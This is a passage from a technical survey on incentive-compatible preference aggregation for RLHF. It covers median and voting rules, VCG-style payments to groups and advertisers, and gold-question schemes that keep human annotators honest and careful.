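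In 1978 Gibbard extended his theorem to voting rules that use lotteries. As Kleine Buening et al. apply it, a strategyproof voting rule must be a random mixture of rules under which one voter decides and rules with only two possible winners. Adding rules with two possible winners hardly helps the colleagues choosing among many restaurants, because such rules can give only a few restaurants a good chance of winning. The shared restaurant may be one that the mixture almost never picks.

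This last step needs more argument than the preprint provides. Gibbard's theorem for rankings requires that honesty be best for every strength of preference compatible with a voter's ranking. The construction guarantees this only for the strengths it assigns, which are 1, slightly less than 1, and almost 0. Strength matters with lotteries because it determines whether a person would prefer a gamble on their favorite to a safe second choice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that a full description of strategyproof rules for such people remains an open problem. The bound is therefore better supported for policies that always give the same response than for policies that randomize.

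The worst-case bound describes only the least favorable set of preferences. The proof uses extreme preferences, in which nearly everybody finds one response excellent and the others are worthless to almost everyone. When annotators agree, letting one of them decide does not reduce welfare. In the 60/40 example that illustrated MaxMin-RLHF, random dictatorship gives an average welfare of 0.544, or 91% of the best possible 0.6. With 100 annotators, the theorem alone would allow a result as low as 1% of the best possible.

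The bound applies to methods that must work for every possible set of preferences and under which no annotator can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues relax both requirements by restricting the kinds of policy problem that can arise and allowing a small gain from lying. A method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting.

### Taking the middle value

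Choosing the middle slip in the thermostat example showed how a restriction can help. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that taking the median is strategyproof when outcomes lie on a line and each person has a single ideal point. A policy has many features, so Kleine Buening and colleagues need conditions under which a developer can treat each one separately.

They assume that the average features that policies can achieve fill a box (a hyperrectangle, when there are more than three features). If the features are formality and length, both on a scale from −1 to 1, then each combination of values, such as formal and short or anything in between, must be achievable by some policy. For a given set of weights, the best policy then sets each feature with a positive weight to 1 and each feature with a negative weight to −1, so only the signs of the weights matter, not their sizes.

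Suppose three annotators report weights of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.5 on formality. The mean is about 0.03, so a developer who maximizes average welfare makes the model formal. The third annotator dislikes formality and can reverse that decision by reporting −1, which moves the mean to −0.13. The median is 0.2 before and after the lie. Any report below 0.2 leaves the median at 0.2, and any report above 0.2 raises it, so the third annotator can't make it negative. The other two already have the sign they want, so they have no reason to risk changing it.

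The same argument applies to every feature, and because the box makes the features independent, no annotator can accept a worse result on one to get a better result on another. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the rule would be exactly strategyproof. With an odd number of annotators, the rule amounts to a majority vote on the direction of each feature. With an even number, the developer must use one of the two middle reports rather than their midpoint. If the middle reports are 0.2 and −0.5, the midpoint is −0.15, and the first annotator could make it positive by reporting 0.6 instead of 0.2.

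Without the box, the median rule can reward lying. Go back to the responses with features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), and let three annotators have these weights:

| | First feature | Second feature | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.4 | B |
| Annotator 2 | 0.6 | 1 | A |
| Annotator 3 | 0.6 | 0 | B |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |

The median weights give A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.45, so A wins although two of the three annotators prefer B. If Annotator 1 reports a weight of 0 on the second feature, the median weight on that feature drops to 0 and B wins by 0.45 to 0.3, which raises her true reward from 0.7 to 0.75. The sizes of the weights matter again because the developer can have more of one feature only by accepting less of the other.

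Real responses involve many such trade-offs, for example between brevity and detail. Ordinary training also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the median method leaves out. With that penalty, a larger median weight on formality would produce a more formal model even when its sign stays the same. The annotator whose true weight is 0.2 could then report 0.4 and get more of what she wants.

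### The algorithm and its guarantees

Developers see people's choices but not the weights behind them, so the method has to allow for error in its estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It has four steps.

1. For each annotator, find the weights that make that annotator's recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the usual Bradley–Terry fit, run on one person's data.
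2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set, a region that contains the annotator's reported weights with high probability. The region shrinks as the annotator answers more comparisons.
3. Pick one point from every annotator's region and take the median of each feature's weights. Doing this for all possible picks produces a set $\mathscr{C}$ of candidate medians.
4. Score every policy by its reward under the least favorable member of $\mathscr{C}$, and return the policy with the best score.

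In symbols, the method returns

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\theta\in\mathscr{C}}\;\langle \theta, z_\pi\rangle, \qquad z_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\phi(x,y)\big],$$

where $z_\pi$ lists the average features of the policy's responses. The minimum is the pessimistic part. It discourages the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data say little about it.

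Estimation error makes the method approximately rather than exactly strategyproof. An annotator whose true weight is slightly positive may have a confidence set that reaches below zero, and pretending to feel more strongly would protect the sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain from any lie is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

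Quadrupling the number of comparisons per annotator halves this bound. If we ignore constants, 1,000 comparisons are plenty for 10 features, since $\sqrt{d/n}$ is then 0.1. With 1,000 features, it is 1, and the bound may guarantee very little.

The factor $\kappa_i$ measures coverage, meaning how well the responses that annotator $i$ compares reveal the value of every possible policy. Guarantees for training on fixed data usually require good coverage of only the best policy, but here a lie might lead to any policy, so the data must cover all of them. Annotators can't affect $\kappa_i$ through their answers, because it depends on the responses the developer showed them. If the developer only needs honesty to be each annotator's best choice when everyone else is honest, the data need to cover only the policy that results from honest reports.

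The constant $C$ can be large because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, from about 5 when that reward is 1 to about 150 when it is 5. Someone who prefers one response very strongly chooses it almost every time, so their choices show that the reward gap is large but not how large.

A second bound limits how far average welfare falls short of what the best policy, $\pi^*$, would achieve:

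$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term accounts for the difference between the median and the mean. The second accounts for estimation error, and $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy, using the annotator whose data cover it worst. More annotators make the first term smaller and the second larger. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must answer four times as many comparisons to keep the second term about the same, so total labeling grows eightfold.

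The welfare bound holds whether annotators are honest or follow any strategy that is never worse for them than another. Such a strategy may exaggerate weights but never reverses their signs. Exaggeration only protects those signs against estimation error, so it doesn't harm the policy, but a developer can't treat the reported strengths as accurate for any other purpose.

### What the median leaves out

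If the three weights on formality are instead 0.1, 0.1 and −1, the median is 0.1 and the model becomes as formal as possible. Two annotators gain 0.1 each and the third loses 1, for a total of −0.8, whereas the most informal model would have given a total of 0.8. The median would still be 0.1 if the third annotator's weight were −0.01, so he can't gain by exaggerating a mild dislike, but a strong dislike also has no more effect than a mild one.

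Kleine Buening and colleagues nonetheless claim that their method converges to the best policy as the number of annotators and the number of comparisons per annotator both grow. The claim relies on a lemma that the median of the annotators' weights approaches their mean as more annotators join, which is true for a symmetric population but false in general.

Suppose two thirds of the population put a weight of 0.1 on formality and one third put a weight of −1. The population mean is about −0.27. With three annotators drawn at random, the median is 0.1 in 74% of draws, and with 101 annotators it is 0.1 in more than 99.9%. Recruiting more annotators therefore makes the median method more likely to choose a formal model, which gives an average welfare of −0.27 when an informal one would give 0.27, a shortfall of about 0.53.

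The mistake is in the lemma's proof, which bounds the probability that at least half of the annotators have weights some distance above the mean. That probability goes to zero only if fewer than half of the population lies that far above the mean. In the example, two thirds lie 0.37 above it. Assuming that all weights are bounded doesn't help, because the weights in the example are bounded.

In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the convergence claim and mention only one condition, policy coverage, which concerns the compared responses and not the spread of opinion. They describe no experiments there, and the March 2025 preprint is purely theoretical. The claim would hold if, for every feature, the population's median weight had the same sign as its mean. A developer can't assume this where a minority, such as students who need the Pell Grant, feels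 strongly.

Replacing the median with another strategyproof rule wouldn't solve the problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe every strategyproof rule as a menu. The other participants' reports determine which outcomes a person can bring about, and the rule delivers that person's favorite among them. When formality is the only feature, a person with a positive weight favors the most formal outcome on the menu, and a person with a negative weight favors the least formal, however strong the preference is. Each person's weight has the same sign in the skewed population as in one where two thirds of people have a weight of 1 and one third have a weight of −0.1. A strategyproof rule must therefore produce the same level of formality for both populations, although the best policy is informal for the first and formal for the second.

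In the skewed population, random dictatorship makes the model formal two thirds of the time and informal one third, for an average welfare of −0.09. That is better than the median's −0.27 but well below the 0.27 from a model that is always informal.

### Voting on each choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the linear rewards but do without the box. They picture a model in use as facing a series of queries, each a choice between two responses. For query $q$, let $\alpha_q$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\langle\alpha_q,\theta\rangle)$, and its impact is

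$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\alpha_q\big(\sigma(\langle\alpha_q,\theta\rangle) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The impact $\psi$ lists how much more of each feature the model delivers, on average, than a coin toss between the responses would. Person $i$'s welfare is $\langle\theta_i,\psi\rangle$, the sum of these amounts weighted by that person's weights $\theta_i$. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they make different choices on particular queries.

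This makes it possible to hold a vote on each query. Each participant reports weights, which imply a preferred response to each query, and the majority decides. Larger weights don't give anyone a larger vote. Since a person's welfare is a sum over queries, and a vote on one query doesn't affect the others, each person does best by reporting honestly. In the example where the median rule rewarded annotator 1 for lying, B wins a direct vote against A, so she has no reason to lie.

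The winners of all these votes may form a pattern that no single set of weights would produce. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can still match the welfare impact of any such pattern, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. A very close match can require extremely large weights, which practical limits on training may rule out.

They also find that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled choices can have the same expected impact as random dictatorship, which draws one annotator by lot and follows that person throughout. This holds if annotators always choose the response they prefer, each labels the same share of every kind of query, and the training queries resemble those the model will receive in use. The reasoning resembles that for Borda scores. At its best fit, the model reproduces the average features of the responses that annotators chose, so each annotator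 adds a separate share to the impact and does best by choosing honestly.

This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which A's supporters gained by lying under ordinary training, because the model uses its scores differently in the two cases. In the earlier example the penalty was weak ($\beta = 0.1$), so a lie that slightly changed the scores could greatly change the model's behavior. Here the model chooses each of two responses with its fitted probability. A developer who sharpens those probabilities to get more consistent answers brings back the incentive to lie.

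Wojtowicz and colleagues take the participants' weights as reported and leave out the estimation errors that Kleine Buening and colleagues spend much of their analysis on. Their vote, like the median, also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, so a bare majority with mild preferences wins every query against a minority that cares intensely. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive other rules for developers who want to protect such minorities. These rules maximize average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Applying them requires knowing how much each person stands to lose, and people who expect their reported losses to count have a reason to overstate them.

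## The case for charging groups for their influence

One way to stop people from overstating their losses is to charge them for the harm their reports do to everyone else. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a sealed-bid auction that does this. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the runner-up and therefore what the others lose. The winner's bid affects whether she wins but not the price, so she has no reason to misstate her value. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to collective decisions in the early 1970s, and economists now call such charges VCG payments. A rule that uses them can pick the outcome with the highest welfare and still be strategyproof, which rules without payments generally cannot.

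Sun and colleagues apply the idea to hospitals or departments that share a model. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members with the same reward function. It reports that function and its size, and the provider trains the policy that maximizes

$$A(\pi) = \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) - D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $V_i(\pi)$ is the policy's value to one member of group $i$, and $D$ is the KL penalty or a similar penalty. A group's payoff is $w_iV_i(\pi)$ minus whatever it pays.

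### Lying when influence is free

Without payments, most groups can gain by understating the value of the response they like least. Sun and colleagues prove this for any group that places some value on every response and likes some more than others. Suppose rewards have a maximum of 1. If a group lowers its reported reward for its least-liked response, the trained policy gives that response less probability and every other response more. The others are worth at least as much to the group, and some are worth more, so its average reward rises. This works whatever the other groups report.

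For example, suppose two groups have one member each. Group 1 values response A at 1 and response B at 0.5, while group 2 values A at 0.2 and B at 1. The starting model gives the two responses equal probability, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5. With honest reports, the policy produces A 35% of the time, which is worth 0.68 to group 1 and 0.72 to group 2. If group 1 instead reports a value of 0 for B, A's share rises to 60%. Group 1's true value rises to 0.80 and group 2's falls to 0.52, so total welfare falls from 1.39 to 1.32.

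A group that already values its least-liked response at 0 can't report a lower value for it, but it can usually gain by misreporting how much it values a response between the ends of the scale. With a KL penalty, the condition that Sun and colleagues derive means that the group gains by slightly overstating any such response it likes more than the policy's average output and understating any it likes less. The only groups that can't gain this way are those that place every response at one end of the scale or the other, or that like every response in between exactly as much as the policy's average output.

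### What a group pays

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that the provider trains on everyone's reports, and let $\pi_{-i}$ be the one it would have trained if group $i$ had stayed away. Write $A_{-i}(\pi)$ for the provider's objective without group $i$'s value, which leaves the other groups' total value minus the penalty. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = A_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - A_{-i}(\pi^*).$$

The first term is how well the others could have done without group $i$, and the second is how well they actually do. Economists call this an affine maximizer payment, which is a VCG payment with the penalty counted as if it were one more participant's value.

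The charge is easiest to follow without the penalty. Suppose the provider has only two candidate models, and the groups value them as follows:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The provider picks X. Without group 1, it would have picked Y, and group 2 would have had 0.6 instead of 0.2, so group 1 pays 0.4 and keeps 0.5. Group 2 pays nothing because the provider would have picked X without it too.

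Now suppose group 2 claims that Y is worth 0.9 to it. Y's total rises to 1.2 and Y wins, but group 1's value drops from 0.9 to 0.3, so group 2 must pay 0.6. Y is actually worth 0.6 to group 2, so its net gain is zero, whereas it would have gained 0.2 from X without paying anything.

The proof that no lie can ever pay takes one line of algebra. Group $i$'s payoff is

$$w_iV_i(\pi^*) - p_i = \big[w_iV_i(\pi^*) + A_{-i}(\pi^*)\big] - A_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

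The last term depends only on what the others report, so group $i$ can't change it. The bracket is the provider's objective, calculated with group $i$'s true preferences. If the group reports those preferences, the provider chooses the policy that maximizes the bracket, and no other report can improve on that. In the earlier example, group 1's lie about B raises its reward by 0.12 but its charge by 0.18, from 0.05 to 0.23.

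The same argument applies to a group that lies about its size, because the bracket contains the real number of members. If group 2 claims two members instead of one, Y beats X by 1.5 to 1.3, and group 2 again pays 0.6 for something worth 0.6.

An honest group is also never worse off than if it had stayed away and used the model trained for the others. The provider could have chosen that model even with the group taking part, and the group would then have paid nothing. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so an honest group never ends up with a loss. Economists call this property individual rationality.

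These guarantees hold for a group that acts alone under one name. If group 2 registers as two groups, and each claims that Y is worth 1 and X is worth 0, Y wins by 2.3 to 0.9. Y would still win if either of the two dropped out, so neither pays anything. A provider that serves a known list of hospitals can check who has registered, but this would be much harder for a provider that takes reports from the public.

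### How much freedom the provider has

The provider can't simply replace this charge with a more convenient one. Sun and colleagues prove that every payment rule that makes honest reporting a group's best strategy equals this charge plus an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The proof assumes that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the policy, which is true for the KL penalty.

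The proof moves from one possible report to another in tiny steps, and at each step the honesty requirement fixes how much the charge must change. Group sizes are whole numbers, so they can't change in tiny steps. The proof instead connects reports with different group sizes through a report of complete indifference, since the size of an indifferent group has no effect on the model.

An indifferent group pays zero under the formula, so a provider that never wants to pay a group can add to the charge but not reduce it. Sometimes a group gets almost nothing out of the model, and adding more than a tiny amount to its charge would leave it with a loss.

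The charges depend on how much the groups' wishes conflict, not on the cost of training, although Sun and colleagues present them as a way to divide that cost. Leaving the penalty aside, groups that all want the same model pay nothing, and the provider recovers none of its costs. The provider could add a fixed fee without changing the groups' incentive to report honestly, but a group with little to gain might then stay out.

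### Noise and extra training runs

In practice the provider uses estimates of the reward functions that groups report. Suppose each estimate differs from the reported function by at most $\varepsilon$ for any response. Sun and colleagues show that a group can then gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its reward function. The factor of 2 arises because errors can make the policy produced by honest reporting look up to $w_i\varepsilon$ worse than it is and make another policy look better by the same amount.

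If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, each member could gain up to 0.1 from a lie. Sun and colleagues expect groups to be honest when finding the best lie takes more effort than the gain is worth. This argument is stronger for small groups, because a group's total possible gain grows with its number of members, while the effort of finding a lie may not. They also assume that each group submits a whole reward function, and leave the case where groups submit only comparisons to later research.

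Computing the charges is expensive. For each group, the provider needs the model it would have trained without that group, so $n$ groups require $n$ extra training runs. Charging each of the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT would have meant about 40 more. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The provider can use the versions of the model that it saved during the main run and, for each group, take the one that the others would have liked best. This requires no extra training and never produces a negative charge. But the saved versions depend on the group's own report, so a lie could sometimes pay, though it would be hard to plan.
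- The provider can train without each group but stop early. The comparison model then doesn't depend on the group's report, so in theory honesty remains best. But the half-trained model may be worse for the others than the final one, in which case the charge is negative and the provider has to pay the group.

Even with either shortcut, the proof assumes that the provider finds the best policy exactly in the main run, but real training only approximates it. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject standard VCG payments for this reason, since a group might be able to steer an imperfect search by lying. The bound of $2w_i\varepsilon$ covers errors in the reward functions but not a failure to find the best policy.

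### Tests with Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tested the charges with Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, on two tasks, each with two groups. In the assistant task, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted humor. In the Reddit summary task, one group cared about faithfulness to the post and the other about general quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

In the experiments, a group could lie by overstating its size or by subtracting part of the other group's reward function from its own, which made it seem more hostile to whatever the other group liked. Both lies got the group a model it valued more when there were no charges, but once groups were charged, honesty gave the highest payoff in every case.

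To save computation, the researchers trained one model for each reward function, blended the models' weights in various proportions and had the provider choose from the resulting list. Existing reward models stood in for human groups. The provider could find the best model on the list exactly and compute the charges from the same list, so the proof already guaranteed that honest reporting would work best. It was more informative to find that groups could gain by lying when there were no charges. Even simply overstating a group's size could change which model the provider chose.

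### Charging annotators and advertisers

Other researchers have proposed charging for influence in different settings. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging individual annotators. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) and work by Soumalias and colleagues consider advertisers who pay to influence what a model writes.

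| | What participants report | Who pays | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A reward function and a group size | Groups that share a model | Honesty is always best, and the policy has the highest welfare after the penalty |
| Park and colleagues | Probabilities for the candidate answers | Individual annotators | Honesty is always best, and the pooled answer is as close as possible to everyone's opinions |
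| Dütting and colleagues | One bid each, since the designer already has their models | Advertisers | A higher bid never moves the text further from what the advertiser wants, and a better result costs more |
| Soumalias and colleagues | Rewards for a list of candidate replies | Advertisers | Honesty is always best, even if the list is short |

Park and colleagues ask annotators to divide 100% among the candidate answers instead of picking one, and then pool the results. They show that an annotator can gain by misreporting when the pooling rule takes the lowest percentage anyone gives each answer and rescales these to add up to 100%. Suppose one annotator wants a 60/40 split between two answers and everyone else wants 20/80. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest percentages are 20 and 40, so the pooled split is 33/67. If the first annotator reports 87/13 instead, the lowest percentages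 are 20 and 13, and the pooled split becomes about 60/40, as he wanted.

Their remedy charges each annotator for moving the pooled answer away from what the others want. If $d(P_j,q)$ measures how far a pooled answer $q$ is from annotator $j$'s reported opinion $P_j$, the charge is

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, q^*) - \min_q \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, q),$$

where $q^*$ is the pooled answer that minimizes the total distance for everybody. This is the same charge as before, with closeness to one's opinion in place of reward. It is much cheaper to compute, because the pooling happens separately for each question before any training begins. In return, Park and colleagues have to assume that annotators care about the pooled answer to each question. Someone who cares about the finished model may still have reasons to lie, since one answer can affect how the model responds to many other prompts.

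Dütting and colleagues run an auction for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model writes. Each advertiser has its own language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. One version of the auction averages these probabilities, weighting each advertiser by its bid. In an example with an invented airline and an invented resort, middling bids produce an advertisement that mentions both. An advertiser pays only if its bid changed the token, and the price is the lowest bid that would have changed it.

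Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead breaks the guarantee in the table. Two advertisers that both want a token to appear 50% of the time can get it 56% of the time when their bids are equal. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero to match its rival's therefore moves the token's probability away from what it wants.

The larger limitation is that the auction assumes advertisers submit models that reflect their true preferences. Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an advertiser could usefully misrepresent its model one token at a time, but Soumalias and colleagues call the auction easy to manipulate. Suppose two advertisers bid the same amount, one wanting a 60/40 split between two tokens and the other 20/80. The average is 40/60. If the first advertiser instead submits a model that always picks the first token, the average becomes 60/40, the split it wanted.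 The lie also raises its payment, so it may not be worthwhile, but the auction's guarantees don't rule it out.

Soumalias and colleagues point to another risk, that an advertiser might pay for "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the bidding for the next token, which should have been its name.

Their own mechanism, MOSAIC, works on whole replies. A language model writes $M$ candidates, and each advertiser reports a reward for every candidate. The platform then draws one reply at random, favoring those with high total rewards and those that its ordinary model would be likely to write. As $M$ grows, the probability of drawing a given reply approaches its probability under the policy that maximizes the advertisers' total reward minus the KL penalty.

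Honesty is best even when $M$ is small. Among all lotteries over the given candidates, the platform chooses exactly the one that maximizes its objective, so the VCG argument holds for that short list even if much better replies are missing from it. For candidates $y_1,\dots,y_M$, an honest advertiser's expected payoff is

$$U_i = \tau\log\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_{-i}(y_j)\,\exp\!\big(r_i(y_j)/\tau\big),$$

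where $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, $r_i$ is the advertiser's reward and $\pi_{-i}$ is the lottery the platform would have used without that advertiser's rewards. This is the payoff that Sun and colleagues' formula would give if these $M$ replies were the only ones possible.

The list of candidate replies must not depend on the reported rewards, but it can depend on who the advertisers are. Soumalias and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 and two advertisers. They got better results with four candidates from a model that was given descriptions of the advertisers than with 20 from a model that wasn't. With 20 candidates and the descriptions, the replies came close to an estimate of the optimum. The advertisers write these descriptions, so the platform has to check that they are accurate.

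An advertiser can still end up with a loss under MOSAIC, because it may dislike every candidate reply and the user will see one whether or not it takes part. Users don't report any preferences. Their interests count only through the penalty for moving away from the ordinary model, so they may not get the replies they want even if every advertiser is honest.

### Rich groups and paid annotators

VCG payments measure value in money, and a dollar is worth less to the rich. In the earlier choice between models X and Y, suppose group 2 is wealthy enough to pay two dollars for each point of value, while group 1 would pay one. If both groups report honestly in dollars, group 2 values X at 0.4 and Y at 1.2, so Y now wins by 1.5 to 1.3. Group 2 pays 0.6 and is left with a net value of 0.6. The provider has switched from X to Y only because group 2 has more money.

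Sun and colleagues limit the size of reported rewards, which stops a rich group from just reporting larger numbers. But if the provider counts points equally and charges one dollar per point, group 2 has a reason to lie again, because getting Y instead of X is worth 80 cents to it and costs 60 cents.

A provider that knows how wealthy the groups are can avoid this by fixing weights in advance. It could count group 2's dollars at half their value when choosing the model and double group 2's charge. X would then win, and getting Y by lying would cost group 2 $1.20 for a gain of 80 cents. But groups would have a reason to appear poor before the provider set the weights. Giving every group the same number of credits doesn't work either, because nobody minds spending credits that have no other use.

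This objection is more serious in some settings than in others. Departments that share a budget can reasonably compare their needs in money. Advertisers expect to get more by paying more, and Dütting and colleagues say explicitly that bids determine each participant's weight. But few people would accept that the answers of a model serving the general public should depend on what each person could pay.

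Charging annotators is also difficult in practice, because companies pay them and few people would take a job in which they might owe their employer money. Park and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone charges annotators today. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company could build it into personalized payments.

A company could pay each annotator a fixed fee minus the charge, since the fixed fee doesn't change anyone's incentive to be honest. The fee would have to be at least as large as the highest possible charge. When many annotators take part, each has so little effect on the model that the charge may be a fraction of a cent, and calculating it with Sun and colleagues' formula would take an extra training run. Wages and bonuses are a better incentive for hired workers who don't care how the model behaves.

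### Goals that no charge can support

The formula works only if the provider's objective adds up the groups' values. Sun and colleagues note that this excludes MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the value to the worst-off group, and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' values. With such objectives, in some simple cases no charging formula makes honest reporting a group's best choice.

Group 2 still values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.6. If group 1 values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.3, the worst-off group gets 0.2 under X and 0.3 under Y, so the max-min rule picks Y. If group 1 instead values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.1, the worst-off group gets 0.2 under X and 0.1 under Y, so the rule picks X.

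Group 1 can get either model by sending the right report, so the extra charge for X must be the same whatever group 1's true preferences are. Otherwise, group 1 would send whichever report got X for the lowest charge. In the first case, X is worth 0.6 more than Y to group 1, so the extra charge must be at least 0.6 to keep it from lying to get X. In the second, X is worth only 0.1 more, so group 1 would lie to get Y if the extra charge exceeded 0.1. No single charge can therefore prevent lying in both cases.

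Nash welfare fails in a similar way because its choice depends on the ratios between values. Given group 2's values, it picks X only if group 1 values X more than three times as much as Y. If group 1 values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.4, Nash welfare picks Y, although X is worth 0.5 more to group 1. If group 1 values X at 0.4 and Y at 0.1, it picks X, which is worth only 0.3 more. To keep group 1 honest in both cases, the extra charge for X would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.3, which is impossible.

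A developer who wants both honest reports and protection for a vulnerable group can still give that group a larger fixed weight in the total. The developer has to set this weight before seeing any reports, and so has to know in advance which group will need protecting.

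## The case for paying annotators for honest and careful answers

A hired annotator who doesn't care how the model behaves has no reason to slant his answers, but he may not bother to read. Comparing two long responses takes minutes, while clicking on one takes a second, and the company gets the same kind of label either way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, report that researchers have found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. In their account, annotators who are tired or lack expertise can give bad labels without meaning harm, and without checks people drift towards answers that save effort.

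In their model, an annotator reads a share $\eta$ of the comparisons properly and flips a coin for the rest. A careful answer counts as a random draw from the population, so if a fraction $p$ of people prefer response A to response B, the annotator picks A with probability

$$\eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

If 70% of people prefer A, but annotators read only half of what they label and guess at random on the rest, only 60% of the labels favor A, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41. When everyone is equally careless, the Borda ranking stays the same because random guesses move every win rate towards one half in the same proportion. Carelessness does more harm when it is uneven. For example, if A's supporters read everything and B's supporters read only half, B's share of the labels falls from 30% to 22.5%.

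Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The company (the principal) can't observe $\eta$, and the annotator (the agent) chooses it to maximize the value of his pay minus the cost of his effort. The company therefore has to tie pay to something it can observe.

### Gold questions

A company can mix in gold questions, whose answers it has already fixed, and pay a bonus to annotators who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using questions that any careful reader would answer the same way and that look like all the others, since otherwise annotators will answer only the gold questions carefully.

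The company also needs enough gold questions. With only two, someone who guesses every answer gets both right 25% of the time, and someone who reads half the questions and guesses the rest does so 56% of the time. Requiring 20 correct answers out of 20 would stop both, but it would also punish careful people who occasionally disagree with the official answer. A careful annotator who disagrees on one gold question in 20, on average, gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. A pass mark of 17 is better because 98% of careful annotators reach it, compared with about 16% of those who read half the questions. *Golden Questions* recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

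Adding more gold questions helps less than it would if each annotator's diligence were fixed, in which case the chance of misjudging someone would shrink exponentially with the number of questions. An annotator who is almost sure to pass has no reason to keep reading as carefully, and eases off until they might fail. Their pay then depends partly on luck, and the company has to pay extra because people dislike that risk.

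Liu and colleagues measure how far the company's payoff falls short of what it could achieve if it observed quality directly. If the company monitors $n$ answers and pays a single bonus for passing, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. If pay instead rises steadily with the average quality of the monitored answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and no contract achieves a faster rate. Going from 100 monitored answers to 400 divides the first shortfall by about 2.3 and the second by 4. Steadily rising pay gives every annotator a reason to improve, whereas a single bonus motivates only those close to the pass mark.

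The experiment in *Golden Questions* compared two kinds of check. The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and asked them to pick the safer of two responses. For 45 of them, the two gold questions were ordinary comparisons on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same comparisons with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Passing earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The researchers then looked at accuracy on the seven remaining questions:

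| | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups better, but with so few people the difference between 11.1 and 7.0 points could easily be chance. The added instructions also sometimes contradicted the task. One required annotators to select a response that explained how to hurt a former partner through social media, although they were supposed to choose the safer response. More importantly, the experiment had no comparison group without the bonus, so the results show that gold questions can identify careful annotators but not that the bonus made anyone more careful.

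All nine questions had fairly clear answers, and gold questions work best on questions like these. On questions of taste, they give the company little evidence of whether an annotator was careful. An annotator who has read enough to see that two responses differ only in style can conclude that this is not a gold question and answer at random. The company also can't distinguish someone whose careful judgment differs from the official answer from someone who didn't read the responses. A gold label also implies that the annotator's job is to find an answer that somebody else has settled. Choosing gold questions by a reward model's confidence adds to the risk of mistaking careful disagreement for carelessness, since the model learned its confidence from earlier annotators. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with more than 90% of human labels among the tenth of comparisons where it was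 most confident, but some labels still differed.

Liu and colleagues propose monitoring whether each annotator agrees with himself, which requires no official answer. For instance, the company could ask the same question twice. An annotator who flips a coin will contradict himself half the time, while a careful one with unusual tastes will not. But the check would miss an annotator who always picks the longer response, since he is consistent too. Screening for consistency can also change the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

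### Paying for agreement

A company can do without official answers by comparing annotators with one another. Under output agreement, the simplest such scheme, an annotator earns a bonus if his answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer who saw the same question. This works well when the question has a right answer that most careful people will find, because each annotator's best guess at a peer's answer is then his own.

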